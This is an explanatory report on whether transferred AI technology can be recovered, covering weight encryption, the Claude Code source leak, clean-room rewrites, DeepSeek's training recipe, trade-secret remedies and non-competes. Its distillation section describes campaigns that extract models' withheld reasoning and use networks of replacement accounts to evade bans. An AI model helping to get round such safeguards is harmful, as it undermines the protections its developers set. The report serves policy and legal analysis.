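This design is sensible but less secure than keeping the file at home, because the partner has the chips in its own building and can take as long as it likes to attack them. Security researchers with physical access have broken several kinds of protected hardware, and a partner that did so even once would have an ordinary file that needs no key. There doesn't seem to be a public case of an owner using expired keys to shut down a foreign partner's copy of a valuable model, so nobody knows how well this would work in a dispute between governments.

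Both designs have to be in place before the transfer, because encrypting the owner's remaining copies has no effect on an unencrypted copy that someone else already has. In the invented purchase, the start-up could have kept its model on its own servers and let the buyer send queries until the home government finished its review. The buyer would probably have objected, since it was paying for the right to alter the model and build on it. A government that wants this protection may therefore have to make it a condition of approving the deal.

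## Can leaked code and training recipes be taken back?

An AI company can keep its weights on its own servers, but it often has to install software on its customers' computers, and one careless release can give away the source code. Anthropic made this mistake on 31 March 2026 with Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run programs on a developer's machine. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that a new version included a *source map* of about 60 megabytes. Source maps link the compressed code that customers receive to the readable code that programmers wrote, to help trace errors. According to Trend Micro, Anthropic's build software creates these maps by default, and nobody had set the packaging step to leave them out.

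The map led to an archive of 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code, according to *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on the personal blog wshoffner.dev. The security researcher Chaofan Shou spotted it within hours. Anthropic withdrew the version, blamed human error and said no customer data or credentials had leaked.

The archive contained no model weights. As heise online's *Claude Code Leak* points out, it exposed the software around Anthropic's models, not how the models themselves work. Manus had sold Meta much the same kind of software. Someone with all 512,000 lines would still have had to pay for access to Claude or connect the code to another company's model. But a competitor could learn how Anthropic's engineers had turned a model into a useful agent.

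### What the takedown removed

Copies spread across GitHub the same day. Anthropic sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law that lets copyright owners have infringing copies removed from websites. The notice concerned one repository and nearly 100 *forks*, copies that GitHub keeps linked to the original. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. According to Ars Technica, GitHub explained that Anthropic had alleged that "all or most of the forks" infringed to the same extent as the parent.

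Many of the 8,100 repositories that GitHub took down were legitimate forks of a public repository that Anthropic maintains. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, a legal analysis, recounts that Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, so GitHub could restore the others. Anthropic therefore still wanted only about 1 percent of the 8,100 removed. The large number mostly reflects how GitHub treats linked copies and is a poor measure of how far the code had spread.

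The narrower takedown was accurate, but it could only reach GitHub, and the code was also on decentralised platforms that do not respond to such notices. Anthropic was in much the same position as Meta had been with LLaMA, except that leaked weights can't be used without a copy of the file, while anyone who has read leaked code can write a new program that does the same job.

### Rewriting the code

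Within hours of the leak, a Korean developer had used AI tools to produce a version in another programming language, Python. The project was called Claw-Code, and a Rust version followed.

American copyright law protects the way a programmer wrote a program, but not ideas, procedures or methods of operation. Suppose the leaked code showed that an agent makes fewer mistakes if it writes its plan to a file and rereads the file before each step. Anyone may write their own tool that does this. They may not translate Anthropic's files line by line into another programming language, because a translation counts as a copy. Courts sometimes protect a program's detailed structure too, so a looser rewrite in another language can also infringe.

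Companies that want to guard against claims of copying use a *clean room*. One team reads the original program and writes a description of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes a program from that description. In the 1980s Phoenix Technologies used this method to make start-up software compatible with IBM's personal computer, and the separation gave it evidence that its programmers could not have copied IBM's code.

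Claw-Code's developer called the Python version a clean-room rewrite, but the work began with reading the original's structure. The project says independent audits found none of Anthropic's proprietary code in it. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* calls this legally untested without a direct comparison of the two programs.

Clean-room rewrites of software used to be expensive, which protected companies even where copyright did not. Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI*, a law firm's note, estimates that a job that once took a team of engineers many months might now take one developer with AI agents less than a week. Its example is chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. A maintainer had Claude rewrite it, and the result shared less than 1.3 percent of its code with any earlier version.

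The chardet rewrite also has a flaw that many AI rewrites may share. The software developer Simon Willison points out that Claude had very probably seen chardet during training, so it may have learned much of the old code before writing the new version. He leans towards thinking the rewrite is legitimate but finds the arguments on both sides credible.

American copyright requires a human author, and Claude had written much of Claude Code, so it also isn't clear how much of the code Anthropic could claim copyright in. No court seems to have ruled on this for Claude Code.

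The takedown made the original files harder to find, which probably put off some casual users and certainly put off companies with cautious lawyers, but it could not take back the design. Anthropic still had the models, though, and an old version of a tool that its engineers change constantly soon loses value. There is no good public evidence of how much business the leak cost.

### What a training recipe holds

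Claude Code's source shows how to use a model that someone else trained. A training recipe is more valuable to a serious competitor because it helps the competitor make its own model. The best public test of how much a written recipe conveys is R1, a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

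The heart of the recipe is a form of *reinforcement learning*, training by trial and reward. The model writes a group of answers to the same maths problem, and a program gives each one a score, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two answers out of eight are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the weights to make the reasoning in the right answers more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. After many thousands of rounds, the model gets much better at maths.

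DeepSeek's paper also gave the order of the stages. The engineers started with a few thousand worked examples, applied reinforcement learning, used the improved model to generate most of a new set of about 800,000 examples, trained on those, and finished with more reinforcement learning. They also described two approaches that had not worked for them. Such disclosures are rare and useful to competitors, since a failed run can cost as much as a successful one.

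| Part of the recipe | Does it fit in a document? | What DeepSeek's January 2025 paper gave |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method and scoring rules | Yes | A clear description |
| Order of the training stages | Yes | A clear description |
| Settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step | Yes | Very few |
| Training data | Only a description does; the data are separate files | Approximate amounts, no data |
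| Training code | It needs its own files | None |
| Failed approaches | Partly | Short notes on two |
| Knowing when a run is going wrong, and why | Hardly at all | Nothing |

### How far the recipe got other people

Four days after the paper came out, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, announced that he and his colleagues had reproduced its central effect for under $30 of computing. They trained a small model to play Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, and it learned to check and revise its own attempts. The idea had therefore spread within days, although a model trained to play one number game is far less capable than R1.

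DeepSeek reported that its reinforcement learning took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 47 percent on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. A team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried the published method on a Qwen model of the same size and got only 30 percent. The team then looked for what was missing and reached 50 percent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. It published the resulting training system, DAPO, in March 2025.

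One of their improvements follows from the formula above. If all eight answers to a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens more often as the model improves, wasting a growing share of the computing power. The team had their software replace such problems with new ones, and in their tests this last change raised the score from 42 to 50. The change can be described in one sentence. DeepSeek's engineers had presumably dealt with the same difficulty, but readers of their paper had to find a fix for themselves.

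In late January, Hugging Face set out to rebuild the whole pipeline in public, including the data and code that DeepSeek had not released. By late May it had matched one of the smaller models DeepSeek released alongside R1. Reproducing the full-size model is a much bigger job, and few groups have the computing power for it.

A strong team therefore needed about two months to turn the paper into results as good as DeepSeek's on a mid-sized model. This was a favourable case, because DeepSeek wanted people to use its work and had released the weights of the model it started from, so other teams could skip the most expensive stage. A buyer that had spent six months in the same office as the recipe's inventors would be even better placed, because it could have asked them why its score was stuck at 30. If a government made that buyer return every document, the buyer would lose little beyond the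 convenience of looking things up.

### Capability that moves through answers

For another comparison in their paper, DeepSeek's engineers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on examples that came mostly from R1, instead of applying the recipe. It scored about 73 percent on the same competition, against 47 percent with the recipe, so for a model of that size, R1's answers were more useful than the method that had produced R1.

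Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. When a company distils its own model, the student can learn from the teacher's internal calculations, including the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next word. A customer of a hosted model receives only text, so it has to train its student on questions and answers. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, counts distillation as authorised if it happens inside one company or under an open model's permissive licence. American developers generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models.

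The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 were unevenly spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. For comparison, DeepSeek had used 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models. The 150,000 exchanges could still matter if the questions were well chosen, and Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which would supply the scores for reinforcement learning. But 150,000 exchanges seem too few to explain most of what DeepSeek's models can do.

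Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to WDEZ, a radio station's news site. It linked them to some 3,500 accounts. If those accounts sent everything, each averaged about 43,000 exchanges, more than 60 times the average in the February report. Anthropic also attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. It alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations through Claude and kept the responses as training data. Such traffic would look far more like ordinary use than a long list of similar questions would.

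OpenAI described a different technique the same month. Its models write out private reasoning before they answer, which OpenAI withholds from customers because it is especially useful for training. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that from early July the operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to get at this reasoning, without breaking its encryption or entering a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

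Outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind any of these accounts, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. But Anthropic describes fairly specific evidence. It says that technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

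American security agencies have backed the companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from September, names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's February report. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and says the Chinese government probably knew. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models. That can't be right for the original versions, because R1 came out in January 2025, months before either American model. The agencies may have meant later updates.

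DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when the journal *Nature* reviewed its R1 paper, saying that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages containing text written by OpenAI's models. In November 2026, neither Moonshot nor Z.AI immediately replied to Reuters' questions about their use of distillation. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

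The US government has responded to distillation mostly with statements. On 23 April, the White House science office accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale campaigns", as the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* notes. Companies feared being put on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported that the administration held off listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions before President Trump met Xi Jinping. By mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

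### What cutting off access achieves afterwards

The owner of a closed account keeps the saved answers and any model already trained on them. The FTC made Everalbum destroy models, but it cannot make a developer in Beijing do the same. If the developer publishes the model's weights, thousands of other people may soon have the capability too.

Banned customers are also hard to keep out. Anthropic found resellers running "hydra clusters", its term for networks of accounts in which a new account replaces each one Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. A developer can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model, and Martindale considers this much harder to stop than direct attacks.

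The argument for cutting off access is that it protects the next model. A model trained on the answers of last spring's Claude falls behind unless it can keep learning from newer versions, much as the former owner of a start-up falls behind when it loses the team. In October Anthropic stopped users from altering the record of a conversation partway through, which Zhou describes as a way to limit the extraction of reasoning. The security agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the data they collect is less useful. This defence is unusual because it spoils the material before it leaves. However, an honest customer whom the company wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing why.

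There are signs that these defences have begun to work. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot's work also slowed, and it turned to Google's and Meta's latest models as substitutes, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If these reports are right, the situation has changed since August, when Chinese developers did not appear to be slowing down.

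The evidence comes from a few anonymous people, and the effect is hard to separate from other causes. Since 19 November, American rules have also required a licence before overseas data centres can supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips, which could delay GLM-5.5 further. In the meantime, Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs like models three or four times its size. Moonshot's move to Google and Meta shows that any defence one company puts up alone is weak, because a distiller can use the best model still open to it.

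### An injunction as long as the head start

Unlike copyright, trade-secret law can protect methods and ideas. It prohibits people from improperly obtaining or using valuable information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. American courts have long had to deal with the fact that a judge cannot make a competitor forget a secret. Their best answer is the *head-start injunction*, which bars the recipient from using the secret for as long as it would have put the recipient ahead.

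In 1965 a federal appeals court approved a two-year ban that kept former employees of a 3M subsidiary and their new company, Winston Research, from using the subsidiary's secrets for a precision tape recorder. 3M's side wanted a permanent ban and Winston wanted none. The court reasoned that two years would deny Winston its unfair advantage without permanently keeping engineers from using their skills. In 1991 the same court upheld an eight-month ban in a dispute over a machine for cutting curly fries. According to the official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state trade secret laws, an injunction should last just long enough to remove the "lead time" gained over honest competitors.

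Suppose the hypothetical buyer improperly learns the start-up's training method on 1 January and has it working on 1 April. Experts persuade the judge that the buyer's own researchers would otherwise have had it working on 1 November, so the head start is seven months. The judge's order takes effect on 1 June, when the buyer has already used the method for two months.

If the ban ends on 1 November, the buyer can resume using the method on the day it would have had it anyway, but it keeps whatever it gained in April and May. The judge can cancel that gain by adding two months and ending the ban on 1 January. The ban then lasts seven months, the same as the head start.

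Now suppose another company publishes the method on 1 August. The buyer could have learned it lawfully from that date. If it needed two months to get the method working, as the ByteDance and Tsinghua team did with DeepSeek's, it would have been ready on 1 October. The head start shrinks to six months, so the ban should end on 1 December. Evidence from reproductions is useful because it lets a court rely on how long real teams took instead of guessing what one company might have invented.

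The judge who makes this order accepts that the secret cannot be returned, and instead bans the buyer from using it for a limited time, hoping to come close to restoring the earlier position. The buyer's engineers still know the method during the ban and may use it openly when the ban ends. This aim seems more realistic than Article 12's demand that the parties to a Chinese deal restore the earlier situation, because experts can at least argue about how many months the ban should last.

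A ban works badly if the court is slow. A trial may come two years after the buyer learned the method, and by then most of the field may have it. Under the Uniform Act's comment, a judge should order no ban once honest competitors have caught up, so the start-up would get money at best. The start-up therefore needs a temporary order within weeks, like the one TuSimple's shareholders obtained, when neither side has had much time to gather evidence about the head start.

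A ban on sales is easy to check because anyone can see whether the buyer is selling the forbidden product. It is much harder to tell whether the buyer's researchers are using the method in private. If they are, the buyer can spend the seven months preparing a better product to release on the day the ban ends. A judge could forbid such research too and appoint an expert to inspect training records, but the buyer's engineers might honestly disagree about which of their ideas came from the start-up.

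The remedy also requires a defendant who gained a lead over others. After the Claude Code leak, everyone could read the files on the same day, so no competitor gained much of a lead over the rest, though Anthropic lost some of its own lead. In distillation cases, the company sells its model's answers to the public, so it may struggle to claim that they are secret. It has a stronger claim to the reasoning it withholds. But an American judge could do little to stop Moonshot from training models in China, and might only be able to keep the resulting models off the American market.

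Even if a buyer within the court's jurisdiction obeys the order, the method can keep spreading, because an engineer who learned it there may later leave for a company the court doesn't know about.

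## Can people be stopped from using what they know?

To stop engineers from spreading a method they know, a court or government has to control where they work, what they work on and whom they talk to. This is only worthwhile if a rival couldn't learn the method from documents. The best-known evidence that documents may not be enough comes from a study of physicists building a laser.

### A laser that nobody could build from a paper

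In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how the technique reached Britain. He interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique on. The laser suited his study because it was small and fairly cheap, and anyone could see whether it worked.

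Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. In four of the 12 main transfers, someone moved for a longer stay.

Even a helpful expert could leave out what mattered, because the experts didn't fully understand their own machines. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. The recipients found the electrodes impossible to make. Yet another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which also worked. Collins gives another example in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring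 and using scientific knowledge*. A physicist with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would know to build a frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Both failed, which suggests that only practitioners can pass the skill on. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to contain a technology, because there may be few practitioners. But each laboratory that built a working laser could then teach others.

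Some of the trouble came from secrecy. Physicists who feared competition answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one admitted to telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins also acknowledged that he had chosen an unusually suitable case, because the field was new and few people had learned the craft as students. By the time he wrote, a much more detailed article had appeared and firms were selling the laser. But some skills stay local for much longer. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) describes Russian measurements of how long sapphire keeps vibrating. Western laboratories took 20 years to repeat them, partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge.

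### What AI researchers carry in their heads

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, P-Zero Research, 2026) divides the skills behind AI research into implementation and *research taste*. Implementation means writing and running the code. Taste is the ability to decide which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them.

For example, a large model's error may suddenly jump in the third week of training. The team can wait for it to settle, skip the latest batch of data, or go back to a saved copy and lose several days of work on thousands of chips. The cause could be bad data, a faulty chip or a setting that worked on a smaller model. An engineer who has seen this before will probably know where to look first.

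Knowing which ideas have failed is also valuable, and this knowledge takes no practice to pass on. An engineer could save a rival months of work by mentioning over lunch that a method was tried at full scale and didn't help.

The comparison with lasers is imperfect, because someone who receives an AI company's code and weights has a working system to experiment on, not just a diagram. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team filled the gaps in DeepSeek's paper in about two months, apparently without help from DeepSeek's engineers. Personal contact seems to speed up the transfer of AI skills, but a strong team can often manage without it.

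The number of people who move also matters. According to Taber's (2013) review, Collins argued in his 2010 book that a significant form of tacit knowledge belongs to communities, not individuals. If that is true of AI companies, one departing engineer takes only part of what the team could do, and a rival would gain much more by hiring the whole team.

### Promises of confidentiality

AI companies generally have their staff promise to keep secrets, and trade-secret law separately requires it. These duties cover particular secrets, not the general skill people gain on the job. An engineer cannot tell a new employer the exact data mix of her old employer's model, but she can use her experience to spot a failing training run. Much of what the new employer is paying for falls between the two. If she advises against an idea, even she may not know whether her doubts come from general experience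 or from a secret experiment at her old employer.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found out how little a former employer can do about this when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. Judge Rita Lin threw the suit out in February 2026, because xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her.

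xAI tried again with a complaint about one engineer, Xuechen Li, and about what OpenAI had wanted to learn from him. In June Lin dismissed the case for good. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that its engineers knew he might have revealed any. Asking a candidate about past projects was a "routine" part of hiring, in her view, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* quotes her concern that a different ruling could expose employers to liability whenever they asked.

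xAI got further against Li himself. It accused him of copying confidential files before he was due to start at OpenAI, and in September 2025 Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. OpenAI says he never worked for it, according to Konduparty (2026). The June ruling did not decide xAI's separate suit against him. So a court acted quickly against one engineer whom xAI accused of taking files, while the others kept their jobs and whatever they remembered.

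### Non-competes and paid leave

A *non-compete clause* bars someone from working for a competitor at all, usually for a year or two. This avoids arguments about what they remember and makes a breach easy to detect. But California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has treated these clauses as void since 1872. An exception for people who sell a business lets the buyer of a start-up bind its founders but not its ordinary engineers. China allows non-competes of up to two years for senior staff and others who know secrets, if the employer pays them during that time.

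Two changes in American state law have let economists measure how much these clauses reduce job changes. In 1985 Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, while passing an antitrust law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers in Michigan and in states that still didn't enforce the clauses. Michigan inventors became about 8 percent less likely to move, relative to inventors in those states. The effect was stronger for specialists in narrow technical fields, who probably resemble AI researchers more than the average inventor does.

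Hawaii made the opposite change in 2015, when it banned non-competes for technology workers. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) used job records that matched workers to employers and found that the ban raised mobility by 11 percent and new hires' pay by 4 percent. It also found that, across 30 states, technology workers were more likely to leave states with stricter enforcement. Strict enforcement may therefore lead some workers to take their know-how out of state.

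These effects are large enough to matter to an employer but far too small to keep a method secret. Suppose ten engineers know a method, and each has a 20 percent chance of leaving for a rival in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Cutting each engineer's chance by a tenth, to 18 percent, lowers the chance of at least one departure only to about 86 percent. A strictly enforced clause would reduce a particular engineer's chance of leaving by more than these averages suggest, because the averages include people who never signed one. But to keep the method secret, such clauses would have to stop nearly everyone who knew it from leaving for a rival.

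Paid leave makes a non-compete easier to defend, because the engineer still has an income. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was keeping some departing staff in Britain away from competitors for up to a year on full pay. The employer hopes that what they know will be out of date by the time they start their next job. AI methods change so quickly that much of what an engineer knew about them a year ago may no longer be useful to a competitor, but judgement about experiments lasts longer. Nobody can easily check whether an engineer on leave is talking to her future colleagues.

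### Keeping one engineer off a project

Waymo, the self-driving car company that Google started, won the most thorough order of this kind in an AI case. Anthony Levandowski, one of its leading engineers, downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving in January 2016 to start a company, which Uber bought later that year. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017.

In May Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski from working on lidar, the laser sensors that many self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings. Uber also had to account for Levandowski's communications about lidar, including spoken ones, and let Waymo's side inspect its work. But Alsup did not stop Uber's self-driving programme. Uber fired Levandowski within weeks for not cooperating.

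Conversations leave no record, so this order made people reconstruct them. But it came more than a year after Levandowski had left Waymo. By then his colleagues at Uber had already heard whatever he had told them, and they stayed on the project.

Uber settled in February 2018 for shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software. In November 2019, Uber told investors that an independent expert had made adverse findings about some functions of its self-driving software, and that it might have to redesign them or pay for a licence. The inspection did find a problem, but the problem was still there two and a half years after the judge took Levandowski off lidar work.

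Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and received an 18-month prison sentence in 2020. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it. By then he had founded another self-driving company.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Prison restricts a person more than any employment contract, and the United States has tried it in a case about AI technology. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and later put the number above 1,000. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to link thousands of processors into a supercomputer for training AI. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he founded a company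 in China, Zhisuan, while still working at Google. Documents indicated that Zhisuan planned to replicate Google's platform and upgrade it for China's needs.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented the theft as being for China's benefit. But in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he described the theft in his ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

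On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Business Today puts at $25,000 and *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts at $2,500. In October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing his conviction.

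The prosecution kept Ding from building Zhisuan in person, and the sanctions should make it harder for anyone else connected with the company to deal with American companies. Neither establishes where every copy of the files went. Even without the files, Ding would remember some of what he learned in more than four years at Google. By the time his sentence and supervised release are over, the knowledge he still has will be several years old, and its age may protect Google better than anything the court ordered.

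The case probably did more to deter others. Engineers thinking of uploading files now know they may be prosecuted years later, while those who change jobs with only what they remember have much less to fear. The most useful effect of such prosecutions may therefore be to make people leave the files behind, so that a rival has to rebuild from memory, which takes longer.

### What governments can restrict

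A mitigation agreement can keep certain people out of certain jobs and computer systems, but it binds the company, so an engineer who dislikes it can usually resign and take her experience elsewhere. TuSimple's employees could work part-time for Hydron without resigning.

American export rules also apply to conversation. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the law generally treats this as an export to China, known as a *deemed export*, and the employer may need a licence. The rules exempt permanent residents and already published information. Employers can comply by checking citizenship before they let people join a project. Officials can inspect those checks, but informal conversations between colleagues go unrecorded.

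The rules also cover only the technology on the government's lists. The Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's newest models, which shut out the company's own non-citizen employees, lasted less than three weeks.

In October 2022 the US government imposed a broader restriction, barring its citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, promptly told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. This kind of rule can't remove skills that Americans have already taught. It works best when the recipient needs continuing help, because officials can see whether someone is still going to the factory.

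Travel bans keep the person, and therefore any future work, inside the country. Beijing used one on the founders of Manus. The United States tried something similar with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Officials suspected him of being a communist, took away his security clearance in 1950 and prevented him from leaving until 1955, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He then returned to China and led the development of its missiles.

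Qian's knowledge of particular American rockets had surely become dated, but he still knew how to plan a research programme and train engineers. If AI researchers are like him, their training recipes would be worthless after a ban of several years, but they would keep most of their judgement.

### Hiring the team without buying the company

Since 2024, large AI companies have often acquired a start-up's expertise without buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to use its models. Inflection continued as a separate business under new management.

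In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Days later another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf, including the product, the brand and most of the staff.

A government that later decided to undo such a deal could cancel the licence, but there would be no shares to hand back. It could perhaps order the buyer to dismiss the engineers, but they would then be free to join anyone else, including a company that worried the government more. American courts have long refused to make people work for a particular employer, so no judge could send the Windsurf researchers back to Windsurf. The founders of Manus went back with their company, but officials had leverage over them and new investors were ready to pay for it.

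Governments therefore have even more reason to review these deals before they close than they do with an ordinary purchase, but they may struggle to find the authority. Foreign-investment rules mostly concern who gains control of a business or its shares. Britain's competition regulator found a way round this problem in September 2024. It decided that Inflection's team and know-how together counted as an enterprise, which made Microsoft's hiring of the team a merger it could review, and then cleared the deal. A security agency could adopt the same reasoning, though it would have to decide how many engineers count as a team.

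### What these restrictions cost

A machine-learning engineer barred from working on machine learning for two years loses much of her income and perhaps her place in the field, even if she has done nothing wrong. The Hawaii study suggests that non-competes also hold down the pay of people who never try to leave. Some legal scholars credit California's refusal to enforce non-competes with much of Silicon Valley's success, because engineers could take ideas from failing companies to better ones. A country that stopped its engineers from changing employers might protect its existing secrets but make fewer new discoveries.

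Confidentiality duties can also hide dangers. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements not to criticise it, after a public outcry. An engineer who believes her company is building something unsafe has to be able to tell a regulator, and a broad order not to discuss her work could stop her from doing so.

Another objection to rules based on nationality is that they treat people as risks because of where they were born. Under its China Initiative, from 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department prosecuted several Chinese-born scientists in cases that later collapsed. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The respondents may have been unusually worried, and some who thought about leaving may stay. But if even a small share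 of them moved to China, they would take more expertise with them than Ding did.

Excluding researchers from sensitive projects by nationality is especially risky for American AI companies. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 did their first degree in China. Shutting them out would slow those projects and give Chinese companies an excellent chance to recruit them. Restrictions on researchers are easier to justify when they apply to a few people with access to a particular secret, regardless of nationality, and end on a fixed date.

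### When a model has the skill

All these restrictions depend on research skill belonging to people, which is becoming less true. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

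Writing code is mostly implementation, so Jaffe and Sherburn designed their test to measure taste separately. They set eight research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model or human taking the test could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

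They scored taste by how much computing time it saves. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a certain result and a model needs 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with an average of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of what the experts cost. The multiplier of the best models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

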